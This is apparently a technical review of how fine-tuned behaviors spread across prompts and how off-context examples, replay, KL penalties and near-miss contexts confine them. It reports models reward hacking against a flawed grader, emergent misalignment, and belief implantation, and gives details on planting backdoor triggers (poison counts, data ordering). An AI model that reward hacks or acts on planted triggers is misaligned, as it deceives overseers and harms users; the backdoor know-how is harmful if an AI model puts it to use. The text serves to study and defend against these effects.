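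The two-weight model has the same property. Throughout training, the off-context logit has risen 1/(1 + a²) times as much as the logit in the training context. The length of training determines how far both logits rise, but the ratio between their increases depends only on a.

Strength of learning does not explain Zhao and colleagues' results, though. Qwen3-4B trained with a helpful-assistant prompt mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With the three prompts from the two-stage experiments, the averages were 63.8% and 0.4%. The model learned the behavior about equally well in both cases, so the prompts must also differ in how much the behavior spreads to other prompts at a given strength of learning.

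Mukherjee and colleagues found one way to change the slope without contrasting data. When they trained only the last three layers of a model, unsafe advice spread less for the same on-topic rate than when they trained only the first three. In the medical example, the slope was 0.37 instead of 0.63. The choice of layers made almost no difference to flattery, which appeared about as often off topic as on topic in both cases. A developer who tries this method would therefore have to check it separately for each behavior.

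### Larger models and a fixed story format

Zhao and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used much larger ones, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, and happens to combine a fixed context with a contrasting one in the same data. In every training example, the user asked for a story and the assistant wrote one about human characters. In some stories, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after someone insulted them. In the others, everyone stayed polite and the advice stayed good.

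After fine-tuning on 6,000 stories, 100 of them harmful, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user became rude, up from 0.3% before fine-tuning. It never did so when the user stayed polite. So the model learned the insult, which varied in training, as a condition for the behavior, but did not restrict the behavior to the story format, which never varied. Part of the behavior may still depend on the format, since the rate was only 16%.

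In the study, helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another. The assistant more often picked up the helpful characters' habit, but when a system prompt made it dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters. This suggests that a behavior spreads between any two personas that resemble each other, and that the default persona has no special role. Zhao and colleagues' correlations can't separate the effect of similarity from that of the default persona if most of their test prompts also resemble the default.

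### Prefixes on training documents

The idea of using a constant context to limit what a model learns is older than the work on personas. Zhang and colleagues used a version they called conditional fine-tuning to train two Llama 2 models on medical textbooks. They began every document with "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook." They excluded this sentence from the loss, so the models weren't trained to produce it, and omitted it at test time.

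Their reasoning starts from an identity. If every document x has a common property c, such as being medical, then

log p(x) = log p(c) + log p(x | c).

Ordinary fine-tuning can lower the loss by raising either term. Raising p(c) means the model comes to expect medical text in every context, and this is often the easiest way to lower the loss because it helps with every document. When the prefix already supplies c, the model only has to learn the second term.

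The results agreed with this. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model noticeably worse at predicting the first few words of general web pages, while conditional fine-tuning hardly changed how well it predicted them. For the smaller model, the KL divergence from the original version on web text was 0.082 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.036 after conditional fine-tuning.

A random identifier made of letters and digits worked about as well as the sentence about textbooks. Before training, the identifier made technological words more likely, but afterward it made medical words more likely, so the model had learned to associate it with medicine. This is hard to explain with personas, and it shows that a model can learn to condition its behavior on an arbitrary constant context.

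Without the prefix, however, the models still answered questions about anatomy about as well as models from ordinary fine-tuning. The fixed context therefore confined only part of what the models learned. A plausible reason is that the prefix is the only clue to the topic at the start of a document. A hundred words later, the text itself makes the topic obvious, and a fact about bones depends much more on the sentence it appears in than on a distant prefix. So what a model learns seems most likely to become conditional on a constant context when the rest of the input doesn't already predict it.

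Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found a similar division in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. At first the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. They then put a meaningless tag at the top of each document, excluded the tag from the loss, and mixed in an equal number of untagged web pages. The model mentioned the claim less often but believed it about as firmly. The web pages served as off-context examples, and leaving them out made the mentions more frequent again, so the tag alone doesn't explain the drop.

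In chat models, even formatting can act as a condition without anyone intending it to. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) trained Llama 2-Chat on school math problems and found that it then complied with harmful requests more often when the test used the same prompt template as the training.

### Warnings that models neglect

A warning that a document is false has much less effect on a language model in training than on a human reader. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document, explaining that someone had written it to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the most egregious claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little effect on belief in more plausible falsehoods. A longer notice that pointed out which parts were false did no better. When the researchers asked the models whether such documents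 were trustworthy, the models easily recognized that they were false.

This failure is now called negation neglect. A LessWrong post, *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, groups it with triggers that leak and with inoculation prompts that only partly work. In all three cases, a developer trains with a context that should change how the model interprets the examples, and the model behaves as if the context were absent. The post also points out a difficulty for this view, because warnings on documents usually fail while inoculation prompts usually work fairly well.

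The difference may lie in how much the context changes the words that follow. A false report reads almost exactly like a true one, so a warning at the top hardly improves the model's predictions once the document is under way. In the two-weight model, the warning would have a small a. According to the post, writing "X isn't Y" instead of "the following is false: X is Y" prevents most of the neglect. With that wording, the model is trained to produce the denial itself.

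Slocum and colleagues also found a fixed context that did work. They trained on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. After they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed the facts. They suggest that the model learned the answers as part of a role and that its ordinary truthful character did not change. This is close to Zhao and colleagues' idea of a local persona.

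A simpler explanation, that the model had little to learn because it could copy the false facts from the system prompt, can account for at most part of the result. The longer warning also summarized the false account, but it didn't stop the model from believing plausible claims. The format also mattered, since the same instruction to pretend prevented belief completely in conversations but only reduced it when placed above a document. A developer who needs to train on false or unwanted material should therefore not rely on a label. An instruction that gives the assistant a role is more promising, and the developer can test it by asking the model about the material without the instruction.

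### When the behavior does not appear at all

Training in one context can also seem to teach nothing, even in that context. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to it. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user who introduced himself as Michael. They then trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. When they asked the copy ordinary questions as Michael, it never answered in German. Even with 100,000 lists, it did so at most 4.0% of the time.

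Their explanation is a relative of the two-weight model, with one weight for the task of continuing number lists and one for the name. The model is a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The penalty works like imaginary examples without the trait, T of them containing only the task and C only the name. After training on n real examples that contain both, the share of the trait that appears when the name occurs in an ordinary question is

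L = 1/(1 + C/n + C/T).

The name is a much smaller part of the input than the task, so C is much larger than T. With the researchers' illustrative values of T = 50 and C = 1,500, L stays below about 3% no matter how large n is. Training attaches nearly all of the trait to the task, which is the shared feature here. Ordinary test questions don't contain the task, so the behavior seems to have vanished. In the two-weight model, by contrast, the behavior leaked everywhere because the shared weight's constant input was present in every test.

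The one exception to the formula is Gemma-3-4b-it, a small model from Google. It learned to answer Michael in German when trained on about 50,000 lists or more, and reached 74.0% in one run with 100,000. It never answered in German when the user had a different name or gave none. Because its training included no examples from other users, this result is a clear counterexample to the claim that contrast is necessary. However, Qwen3-8B did not learn the same condition even from 100,000 lists.

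The failures may be the more important result for someone inspecting training data. Anyone who tested the model trained on the 5,000 lists alone would have had reason to think the lists were harmless. But when Clarke and colleagues trained on the same lists together with ordinary lists for other users, the model began answering Michael in German.

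## Contrast from off-context examples, near-miss contexts and penalties

Suppose a model mentions goblins under every system prompt, and its developer can't switch to a more distinctive training prompt because the product has to run under "You are a helpful assistant." The developer can still make training also depend on what the model does in other contexts, and there are four common ways to do this.

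| Addition to training | Example | Information it adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary off-context examples | A question without the persona, with a plain answer from a person or another model | What to do elsewhere, including behavior new to the model | Collecting good answers, which may also change the model's style |
| Replay | The same question, with an answer the model gave before fine-tuning | Behave there as before | Generating the answers and training on them |
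| KL penalty under a reference prompt | The same question without an answer, and a frozen copy of the old model for comparison | Behave there as before, down to the probability of each next token | Running the frozen copy, and control over the training code |
| Near-miss contexts | A question under "You are a patient mentor", with a plain answer | Where the behavior should stop | Foreseeing the likely confusions; too many examples can weaken the behavior itself |

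Replay and the penalty preserve the old model's behavior, so they don't help a developer who also wants to correct what it does off-context. A developer can combine near-miss contexts with any of the other three methods. Under "patient mentor", for example, a person or the old model can write the plain answer, or the developer can use a penalty instead of an answer.

### Ordinary examples and replay

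Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared several such additions in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), with the topic of the request as the context. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four separate sets of harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They counted misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions on the trained topic. The ordinary examples were harmless requests and answers from a public dataset, spread evenly through the training data. For replay, the original model answered a random sample of those requests. The table shows percentages averaged over the four topics.

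| Addition | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained topic | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| 5% ordinary examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| 5% replay | 1.9 | 36.6 | 14.5 |
| 5% selected examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |

A small amount of off-context data removed about nine tenths of the leakage without weakening the behavior on its own topic, and it lengthened training by about 5%. The same amount was somewhat less effective in a 32-billion-parameter model, where ordinary examples lowered average leakage from 30.3% to 5.2%. Larger amounts lowered it further. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows mean little. The general questions also contained no reminders of the trained topics. Dubiński and colleagues found that such reminders can bring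 back misbehavior that ordinary data seemed to have removed.

As Kaczér and colleagues mixed in more ordinary examples, the smaller model gave more incoherent answers to general questions, but more replay had no such effect. In the larger model, an average of 7.4% of answers were incoherent with ordinary examples and 1.8% with replay. Replay probably does less harm because the model already gives its own earlier answers a high probability, so training on them changes little except where the new behavior has begun to leak. Training on answers from other models also changes the model's style and phrasing.

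The selected examples in the table came from the same public dataset. To find them, the researchers used models that they had already made misaligned with data on other topics. They scored each example by

s = (L_mis − L_old)/(L_old + ε),

where L_mis is the average loss of the misaligned models on the answer, L_old is the loss of the original model, and ε is a small constant that keeps short, easy answers from dominating. A high score marks an answer that the original model would readily give and a misaligned one would not. These examples conflict most with the behavior that is likely to leak, so each of them does more to prevent it. Many of the top scorers were refusals, which made the model's other answers less coherent, and the researchers filtered them out. A developer worried about goblins could make a similar selection by scoring plain answers with the leaking model.

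In the last row of the table, Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL divergence on the training examples themselves, so the penalty opposed the trained behavior in the context where it was supposed to appear and nearly halved it. They also taught the model arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped. The model answered 30% to 38% of questions correctly on the swapped versions after ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, so it doesn't block all new learning. It seems to do the most damage when the new behavior contradicts an established one.

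### Holding the model to its old behavior under one prompt

Persona-preserving regularization, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, applies the penalty in a different context from the training examples. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss is

L(θ) = −E[log f_θ(y | s_tr, x)] + E[D_KL(f₀(· | s_ref, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s_ref, x))].

Here θ is the weights being trained, f_θ is the model with those weights, and f₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The left-hand term is the ordinary supervised loss on the demonstrated answers y to requests x under the training prompt s_tr.

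The right-hand term places requests under a reference prompt s_ref and compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to all possible answers, which the dot represents. The term is zero at the start of training and grows only when behavior under the reference prompt changes. Zhao and colleagues used the default context as the reference. Together, the two terms provide context contrast, with goblins under one prompt and the old behavior under another, without anyone having to write the off-context answers.

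This KL divergence averages over the answers of the old model instead of the new one. Written out for one request, it is

D_KL(f₀ ‖ f_θ) = E[log f₀(y)] − E[log f_θ(y)], with y drawn from f₀.

Training can't change E[log f₀(y)], because f₀ is frozen. The remaining term is the supervised loss on answers that the old model produced, so replay estimates the same penalty from a sample of answers. The penalty can use the probability of every possible next token, whereas replay uses only the tokens in the sampled answers. But replay works with any fine-tuning service that accepts examples, while the penalty requires access to the training code. The penalty may not need much more memory, because fine-tuning often trains only a small set of added weights, and switching them off turns the model back into f₀.

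Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on models trained under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt under which behaviors had leaked widely. The table gives the matched rate and then the average off-context rate, in percent.

| Model and behavior | No addition | KL penalty | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 / 39.4 | 61.0 / 4.5 | 62.7 / 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 / 50.5 | 64.0 / 6.1 | 64.7 / 5.4 |
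| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0 / 69.5 | 74.2 / 10.7 | 85.1 / 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9 / 87.1 | 86.7 / 24.5 | 86.7 / 25.0 |

The matched rate never fell by more than 1.2 points, so the lower off-context rates don't come from weaker learning. Replay did about as well as the penalty throughout, as the derivation suggests.

More surprisingly, the penalty also reduced goblin mentions under prompts that were absent from training. The off-context rate is an average over 17 prompts, including a noir detective, a Python programmer and a string of random characters, and the penalty used only the default prompt. Going from goblins in every default answer to goblins in none would have lowered the average by only 6 points. The average for Qwen3-4B fell by 35 points, so most of the reduction must have occurred under the other 16 prompts.

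Zhao and colleagues think the penalty protects a default persona that influences all contexts. The two-weight model predicts the same result without personas, because holding the off-context logit fixed forces the whole change onto the weight that belongs to the training context. Separating these explanations would require using a different reference prompt, such as the merchant, and checking whether it protects other contexts equally well. Either explanation supports holding the model to its old behavior in one ordinary context before collecting examples from dozens of contexts.

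One reference prompt did not remove all the leakage. With either method, the Llama model still hacked rewards in about a quarter of cases under other prompts. Some of these cases may come from test prompts close to the training prompt, such as "You are a tool-using AI assistant". A developer would want to see the rate for those prompts separately.

### Arbitrary triggers with and without a penalty

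Zhao and colleagues also added the penalty to the experiments with the deployment code and the three other fixed lines. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to general questions, first with its training line and then averaged over five other prompts.

| Fixed line in training | No penalty: with line | No penalty: without | Penalty: with line | Penalty: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
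| Deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Homunculus persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| Session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

The penalty raised the gap for the session number from 8 points, the smallest of the four, to 65 points, the largest. The model could evidently detect the number and make its answers depend on it, but plain fine-tuning did not teach it to do so. This is strong evidence against the view that a fixed trigger is enough. It also means that wide leakage is a poor sign of whether a model can tell two contexts apart.

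The homunculus line's advantage over the arbitrary lines disappeared once training included one other context. A prompt's distinctiveness therefore seems to matter mainly when the training data don't establish which contexts the behavior depends on, as the two-weight model predicts.

The five other prompts were the default, a generic assistant and three personas. None contained a different code, date or session number. A model that misbehaved whenever its system prompt mentioned any session number would have scored just as well. These results therefore show that the models learned some condition that includes the trigger, but not how exact that condition is.

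### When the model has to discover the behavior

The same kind of penalty had a different effect in reinforcement learning, where the model has to discover a behavior before reward can strengthen it.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader accepted a test function written by the model, so a test that always passed earned as much reward as a correct solution. Training used a prompt describing an expert Python programmer. The penalty was

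w · E[D_KL(f_θ(· | s_ref, x, y) ‖ f₀(· | s_ref, x, y))],

where y is an answer that the current model has begun to write under the reference prompt, again the default, and the divergence concerns the next token. The weight w was 0.05.

The divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from supervised fine-tuning, which matters for rare behaviors. Suppose the old model uses an exploit once in a million answers and the new one uses it in 5%. Averaged over the old model's answers, the divergence is about 0.05, because those answers almost never contain the exploit. Averaged over the new model's answers, it is about 0.49, so the reversed order is much more sensitive to a behavior the model has just discovered.

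The ordinary policy KL penalty common in reinforcement learning has the same form but uses the training prompt in place of the reference prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave both penalties the same weight. The table shows accuracy in percent under four test prompts, with the variation between training runs, and the range of reward-hacking rates under those prompts.

| Method | Programmer (training prompt) | No system prompt | Helpful assistant | Prompt forbidding hacks | Reward hacking |
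|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 39.3 | 0 |
| No penalty | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 43.3 ± 2.4 | 43.3 ± 5.2 | 44.0 ± 5.5 | 41.8–54.7 |
| Policy KL | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 42.0 ± 2.4 | 38.9 ± 2.1 | 39.6 ± 2.0 | 0 |
| Persona-preserving | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 | 42.7 ± 1.2 | 44.9 ± 3.4 | 0–0.2 |

Without a penalty, the model hacked in 53.6% of cases even under a prompt that told it not to. Persona-preserving regularization reduced hacking to almost zero under every prompt, including the programmer prompt, where the penalty did not apply, so it prevented the behavior instead of confining it to that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the exploit rarer in all contexts early in training, so the model seldom gets rewarded for it. If that is right, a developer who wants reinforcement learning to produce a behavior under only one prompt should check that the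 behavior still appears under that prompt when the penalty is used.

Persona-preserving regularization and policy KL both removed the hacking. Persona-preserving regularization plausibly keeps more of the accuracy gain, since it doesn't penalize changes under the training prompt, but the evidence is limited. Accuracy averaged over the four prompts was 39.5% before training, 44.2% with persona-preserving regularization and 40.3% with policy KL. On the 150-problem test set, the difference between the two methods is about six problems. Their error bars overlap under three of the four prompts, and each method was run only three times.

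The penalty's weight had little effect on hacking. Zhao and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 1, and hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the four prompts in the table, but at the lowest weight it reached 7.6% under a prompt that explained the loophole and told the model to use it. Higher weights mainly reduced accuracy, so a small weight is a sensible starting point.

### How many examples a condition takes

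Security research on planted triggers provides the most systematic counts of how many examples a model needs to learn a condition. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The target behavior was to produce gibberish after a trigger and ordinary text otherwise. No model learned it from 100 triggered documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

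The fine-tuning experiments are closer to a developer's situation. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Each dataset contained equal numbers of triggered and untriggered harmful requests, and the rest was harmless instruction data. Enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many triggered examples the model needed. Their fitted curve implies that an 80% success rate requires about 30 triggered examples in the smallest dataset and about 34 in the largest. Such fits are sensitive to the choice of data, but the increase is clearly small.

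The number of untriggered refusals always matched the number of triggered examples, so the model had one contrasting example for every example of the behavior. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of harmless data, which neither replaced nor diluted that contrast. The experiment therefore doesn't show that off-context data are unimportant, or measure how much contrast a model needs to learn the condition.

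Another of their experiments did vary the amount of direct contrast. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer general-knowledge questions in German when a trigger was present, and all the remaining examples were similar questions with English answers. Between 50 and 90 triggered examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A model can therefore learn a condition even when untriggered examples outnumber triggered ones by more than a thousand to one. Adding a lot of ordinary data to stop a leak is unlikely to erase the behavior, provided the ordinary and triggered examples are mixed.

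The order of the training examples makes a large difference. When Souly and colleagues trained first on all the harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and then on up to 100,000 harmless examples, the success rate fell to nearly zero. The behavior stayed intact when they shuffled the same data together. The learning rate also matters. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 triggered examples to exceed an 80% success rate at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. In the pretraining experiments, putting many triggered examples in the same batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates. These numbers are therefore a poor basis for an exact quota, but they are some reason to spread the examples of a conditional behavior throughout training.

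Off-context examples can have side effects. After fine-tuning, one of the Llama models refused 39% of 100 harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 6% before. A control without triggered examples refused 29%, so most of the increase doesn't depend on the trigger. With only 100 requests, the remaining 10-point difference could be chance. A developer who adds refusals or plain answers as contrast should measure whether the model also gives them where it shouldn't.

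### Near-miss contexts and false activation

Training with the full trigger and without it doesn't determine how a model responds to part of the trigger. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) measured this for a model whose trigger was a short phrase. On a sentiment classification task, the full phrase produced the planted behavior 99.23% of the time, and a single word from it did so 20.94% of the time. Including more of the phrase generally raised the rate, so the learned condition was graded.

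Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, studied how near-miss examples reduce such false activation. They trained GPT-J-6B, an older open model, to classify emotions in short messages, and to show a special behavior only when both parts of a condition were present, each in its own section of the prompt. The full condition was met in 480 examples, or 3% of the training set. The near-misses had only one part, or had both in the wrong arrangement, and kept their ordinary answers. When each kind of near-miss had half as many examples as the full condition, the model showed the behavior in 35% of test cases with only one particular part present. When each kind had as many examples as the full condition, that rate fell to 3.4%, and the behavior still appeared in 96% of cases that met the full condition.

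How well this works depends on which near-misses the developer includes. Huang and colleagues first used only examples in which one part was missing. The models still showed the behavior when both parts were present in the wrong arrangement, which training had never included. The data had ruled out responding to one part alone, but not responding to both parts in any arrangement. After the researchers added three kinds of wrong arrangement, false activation was low on those and on two other kinds held out of training. So near-misses have to cover each distinction that the condition depends on, but not every variant.

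Covering them all gets expensive when conditions have many parts. A condition with n parts has

2ⁿ − 2

combinations in which some parts hold but not all, which is 2 combinations for two parts, 6 for three and 30 for five. Arrangement adds more. A developer who wants a behavior only for adult users, on weekends, with a particular persona would do better to test a model without near-misses first, find which incomplete combinations bring out the behavior, and add examples of those.

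Near-misses can also weaken the behavior where the developer wants it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, each part of the condition occurred more often in near-misses than in examples of the behavior, and they suspect that models sometimes learned to give an ordinary answer when they saw those parts. The most striking result came from a model with 30 billion parameters, whose success rate fell from 97% to 50% as the share of examples meeting the full condition rose from 3% to 5%, with near-misses rising in proportion. The rate reached 100% at a 10% share, so the drop may partly reflect variation between training runs. At a 1% share, the model showed the behavior in 51% of the cases that met the full condition and in 39% of those with only one particular part present, which suggests that enough examples to teach a behavior may be too few to teach when not to use it.

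In Huang and colleagues' study, larger models needed a larger share of such examples to perform reliably, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the required number hardly changed with model size. The studies differ in so many ways that the discrepancy is hard to interpret. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues' models had to learn a two-part condition and reject several imitations of it, which is harder than detecting a single trigger.

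A model doesn't always need near-miss examples to learn a fairly exact condition. Souly and colleagues tested their models on similar but distinct triggers that were absent from the training data. One Llama model, trained with 100 triggered examples among 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests when they contained the real trigger, 7% when they contained a similar one and none when they contained no trigger. In a pretraining experiment, false activation by similar triggers rose after several batches of only triggered examples, then fell quickly as the model continued training on ordinary text. A distinctive trigger probably shares little with its imitations, whereas each part of Huang and colleagues' condition was present every time the behavior was correct. It is therefore more urgent to include near-miss examples that contain only part of a compound condition than ones that slightly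 vary an unusual trigger.

Training can also combine near-misses with a penalty. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, needed thousands of models with a known hidden behavior to test a method for detecting it. Each model was meant to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with the right numeric code. The researchers used the ordinary supervised loss when the code was right, and a KL penalty toward the original model when it was wrong or missing. The resulting condition separates one code from another, a distinction that Zhao and colleagues' trigger experiments did not test.

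However, the models tended to show the behavior too rarely. A single question with the right code often failed to bring out the topic, and Goel and colleagues had to ask 20 questions to reveal it reliably. They did not determine whether the penalty or the small number of trainable weights caused this. Either way, a developer who adds near-misses should measure the matched rate again and add more examples from the target context if it has dropped.

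## Which cue the model learns when several fit the data

Off-context examples help only if the intended condition is what distinguishes them from the target examples. Suppose a developer wants playful answers under a playful persona, and collects 500 conversations with the persona and 500 without it. The persona conversations come from a chat app, where people write casually, and the others from a company help desk, where people write formally. The training set has plenty of contrast, but the persona and the casual style always occur together.

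| | Casual request | Formal request |
|---|---|---|
| Playful persona | 500 playful answers | none |
| No persona | none | 500 plain answers |

Four rules for when to be playful fit all 1,000 examples: when the persona is present, when the request is casual, when both are true, or when at least one is. The rules differ only in the two cells with no examples, the persona with a non-casual request and a casual request without the persona. More data from the same two sources would not fill those cells.

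Suppose the developer adds casual requests without the persona and gives them plain answers. These examples exclude the rule based on style alone and the rule that accepts either cue. The intended rule still fits, but so does the rule that requires both cues, which would give a plain answer to someone who writes formally to the playful persona. To exclude that rule, the developer also needs to add the other missing combination, formal requests with the persona, and give those requests playful answers.

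While both cells are empty, the rule that the model learns depends on how easily it can use each cue. The two-weight model can show this if each cue gets a weight:

f = a·w·p + b·v·q.

Here p is +1 with the persona and −1 without it, q is +1 for a casual request and −1 for a formal one, and a and b measure how strongly the model represents each cue before training. The weights w and v start at zero, and the target logit is +4 for playful examples and −4 for plain ones. If p and q agree in every example, gradient descent changes w in proportion to a and v in proportion to b, so the two cues contribute to the final logit in the ratio a² to b².

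If the casual style registers three times as strongly as the persona, it contributes 3.6 of the 4 units. The model then gives playful answers to 96% of casual requests without the persona, but to only 4% of formal requests with it. Although the model fits every training example, it is wrong in almost every case where only one of the two cues is present.

Once the developer adds the casual requests without the persona, the only weights that fit have b·v = 0 and a·w = 4. The style then has no influence, and the model also answers correctly in the cell that is still empty. Unlike this formula, a real network can learn to require both cues, so the developer should at least test that cell.

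### Predictivity and availability

Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers before anyone fine-tuned chat models. For example, networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal markers that differed between hospitals. The markers predicted the diagnosis in the training images but had nothing to do with the disease.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that make a network rely on a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. In the example above, the persona and the style are both 100% predictive and differ only in availability.

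To study how the two interact, the researchers generated artificial data in which an intended feature indicated the right answer 90% of the time and a shortcut did so less often. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it in the input. Because some use of a predictive shortcut is reasonable, they compared each network's reliance on it with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the intended feature, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and deeper networks overused it more. With enough amplification, a network could prefer the shortcut to the more predictive feature.

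In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, linear models stayed close to the best classifier, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias toward the more available feature. The linear model in the calculation above relies almost entirely on the more available cue because the two cues never disagree, so nothing in the data favors either one. In the experiments, the features sometimes disagreed, and a linear model can learn from those cases how well each feature predicts the label. Availability still affects a nonlinear network even when it sees such cases. A few counterexamples therefore may not be enough to correct a language model that finds the wrong cue very easy to use.

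Simple features are often more available. Earlier studies described an extreme simplicity bias, in which networks rely completely on a simple feature and ignore a complex one that is just as predictive. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated a standard test of this bias using images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognize in the bottom half, such as a car or a truck. When the two halves always matched in training, accuracy on mismatched images was 0%. When they matched in 99% of training images, the networks also learned to recognize the harder half.

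### How many exceptions it takes

The best-known example of an agent learning the wrong cue in reinforcement learning comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level.

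Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher shares reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using location as a cue until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

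Later experiments showed that 2% is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and an easier one required different behavior. In two kinds of maze, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until these levels made up about 10% of the total, while in the third, 1% was enough.

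They also proved a result that explains why the share of such levels, α, matters. Suppose the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can already meet this stopping condition, because it loses reward only in a fraction α of the levels.

These percentages don't translate directly into numbers of fine-tuning examples. A generator produced new mazes throughout training, so even 1% amounted to a great many exceptions. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with planted triggers, the number of examples mattered much more than their share of the data, but those experiments had no easier cue that predicted the planted answers.

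Training on rare exceptions more often can also help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. In one of the mazes where ordinary training needed exceptions in about 10% of levels, 1% was enough for all of these methods. But if the levels contain no exceptions, such a method has none to select unless it can create them by editing levels. In fine-tuning, a developer can similarly search the data for examples that the current model gets wrong and repeat them.

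Success at avoiding a shortcut is easy to overestimate. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a possible remedy, reports that an ordinary agent trained with the coin always on the right collected moved coins in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Many of the coins probably lay on the agent's way to the end, so it could collect them without seeking them.

Kirichenko and colleagues studied how to repair a classifier that had already learned a shortcut. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The intended cue is the bird, and the accidental one is the background. The table shows the number of training images for each combination of bird and background.

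| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The two exceptional cells contain 5% of the images. In one experiment, the researchers varied that share and measured each network's accuracy in its worst cell. Accuracy was 38.4% when training included no exceptions, 73.8% when exceptions made up 5% of the images, and 91.9% when they made up half. But when the researchers replaced the test images' backgrounds with plain gray, all three networks scored about 94%. So even the network trained without exceptions had learned to recognize the birds, but it gave the background too much weight.

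The researchers therefore retrained only the last layer of the trained network, using a small set with equal numbers of images from each cell. Accuracy in the worst cell rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background no longer helped with ordinary images. Worst-cell accuracy rose less, from 65.9% to 74.7%, in a text task where the network had to decide whether two sentences contradict each other and words such as "no" and "never" served as the shortcut.

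Language models may often be in the same position as these classifiers. Zhao and colleagues' model could evidently detect the session number in its system prompt, but the number had little influence on its behavior until training also covered the default context. When a model already represents the intended cue, a few examples in the empty cells may be enough to make it rely on that cue instead. They will help less if the model first has to learn to represent the cue.

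### Matched pairs

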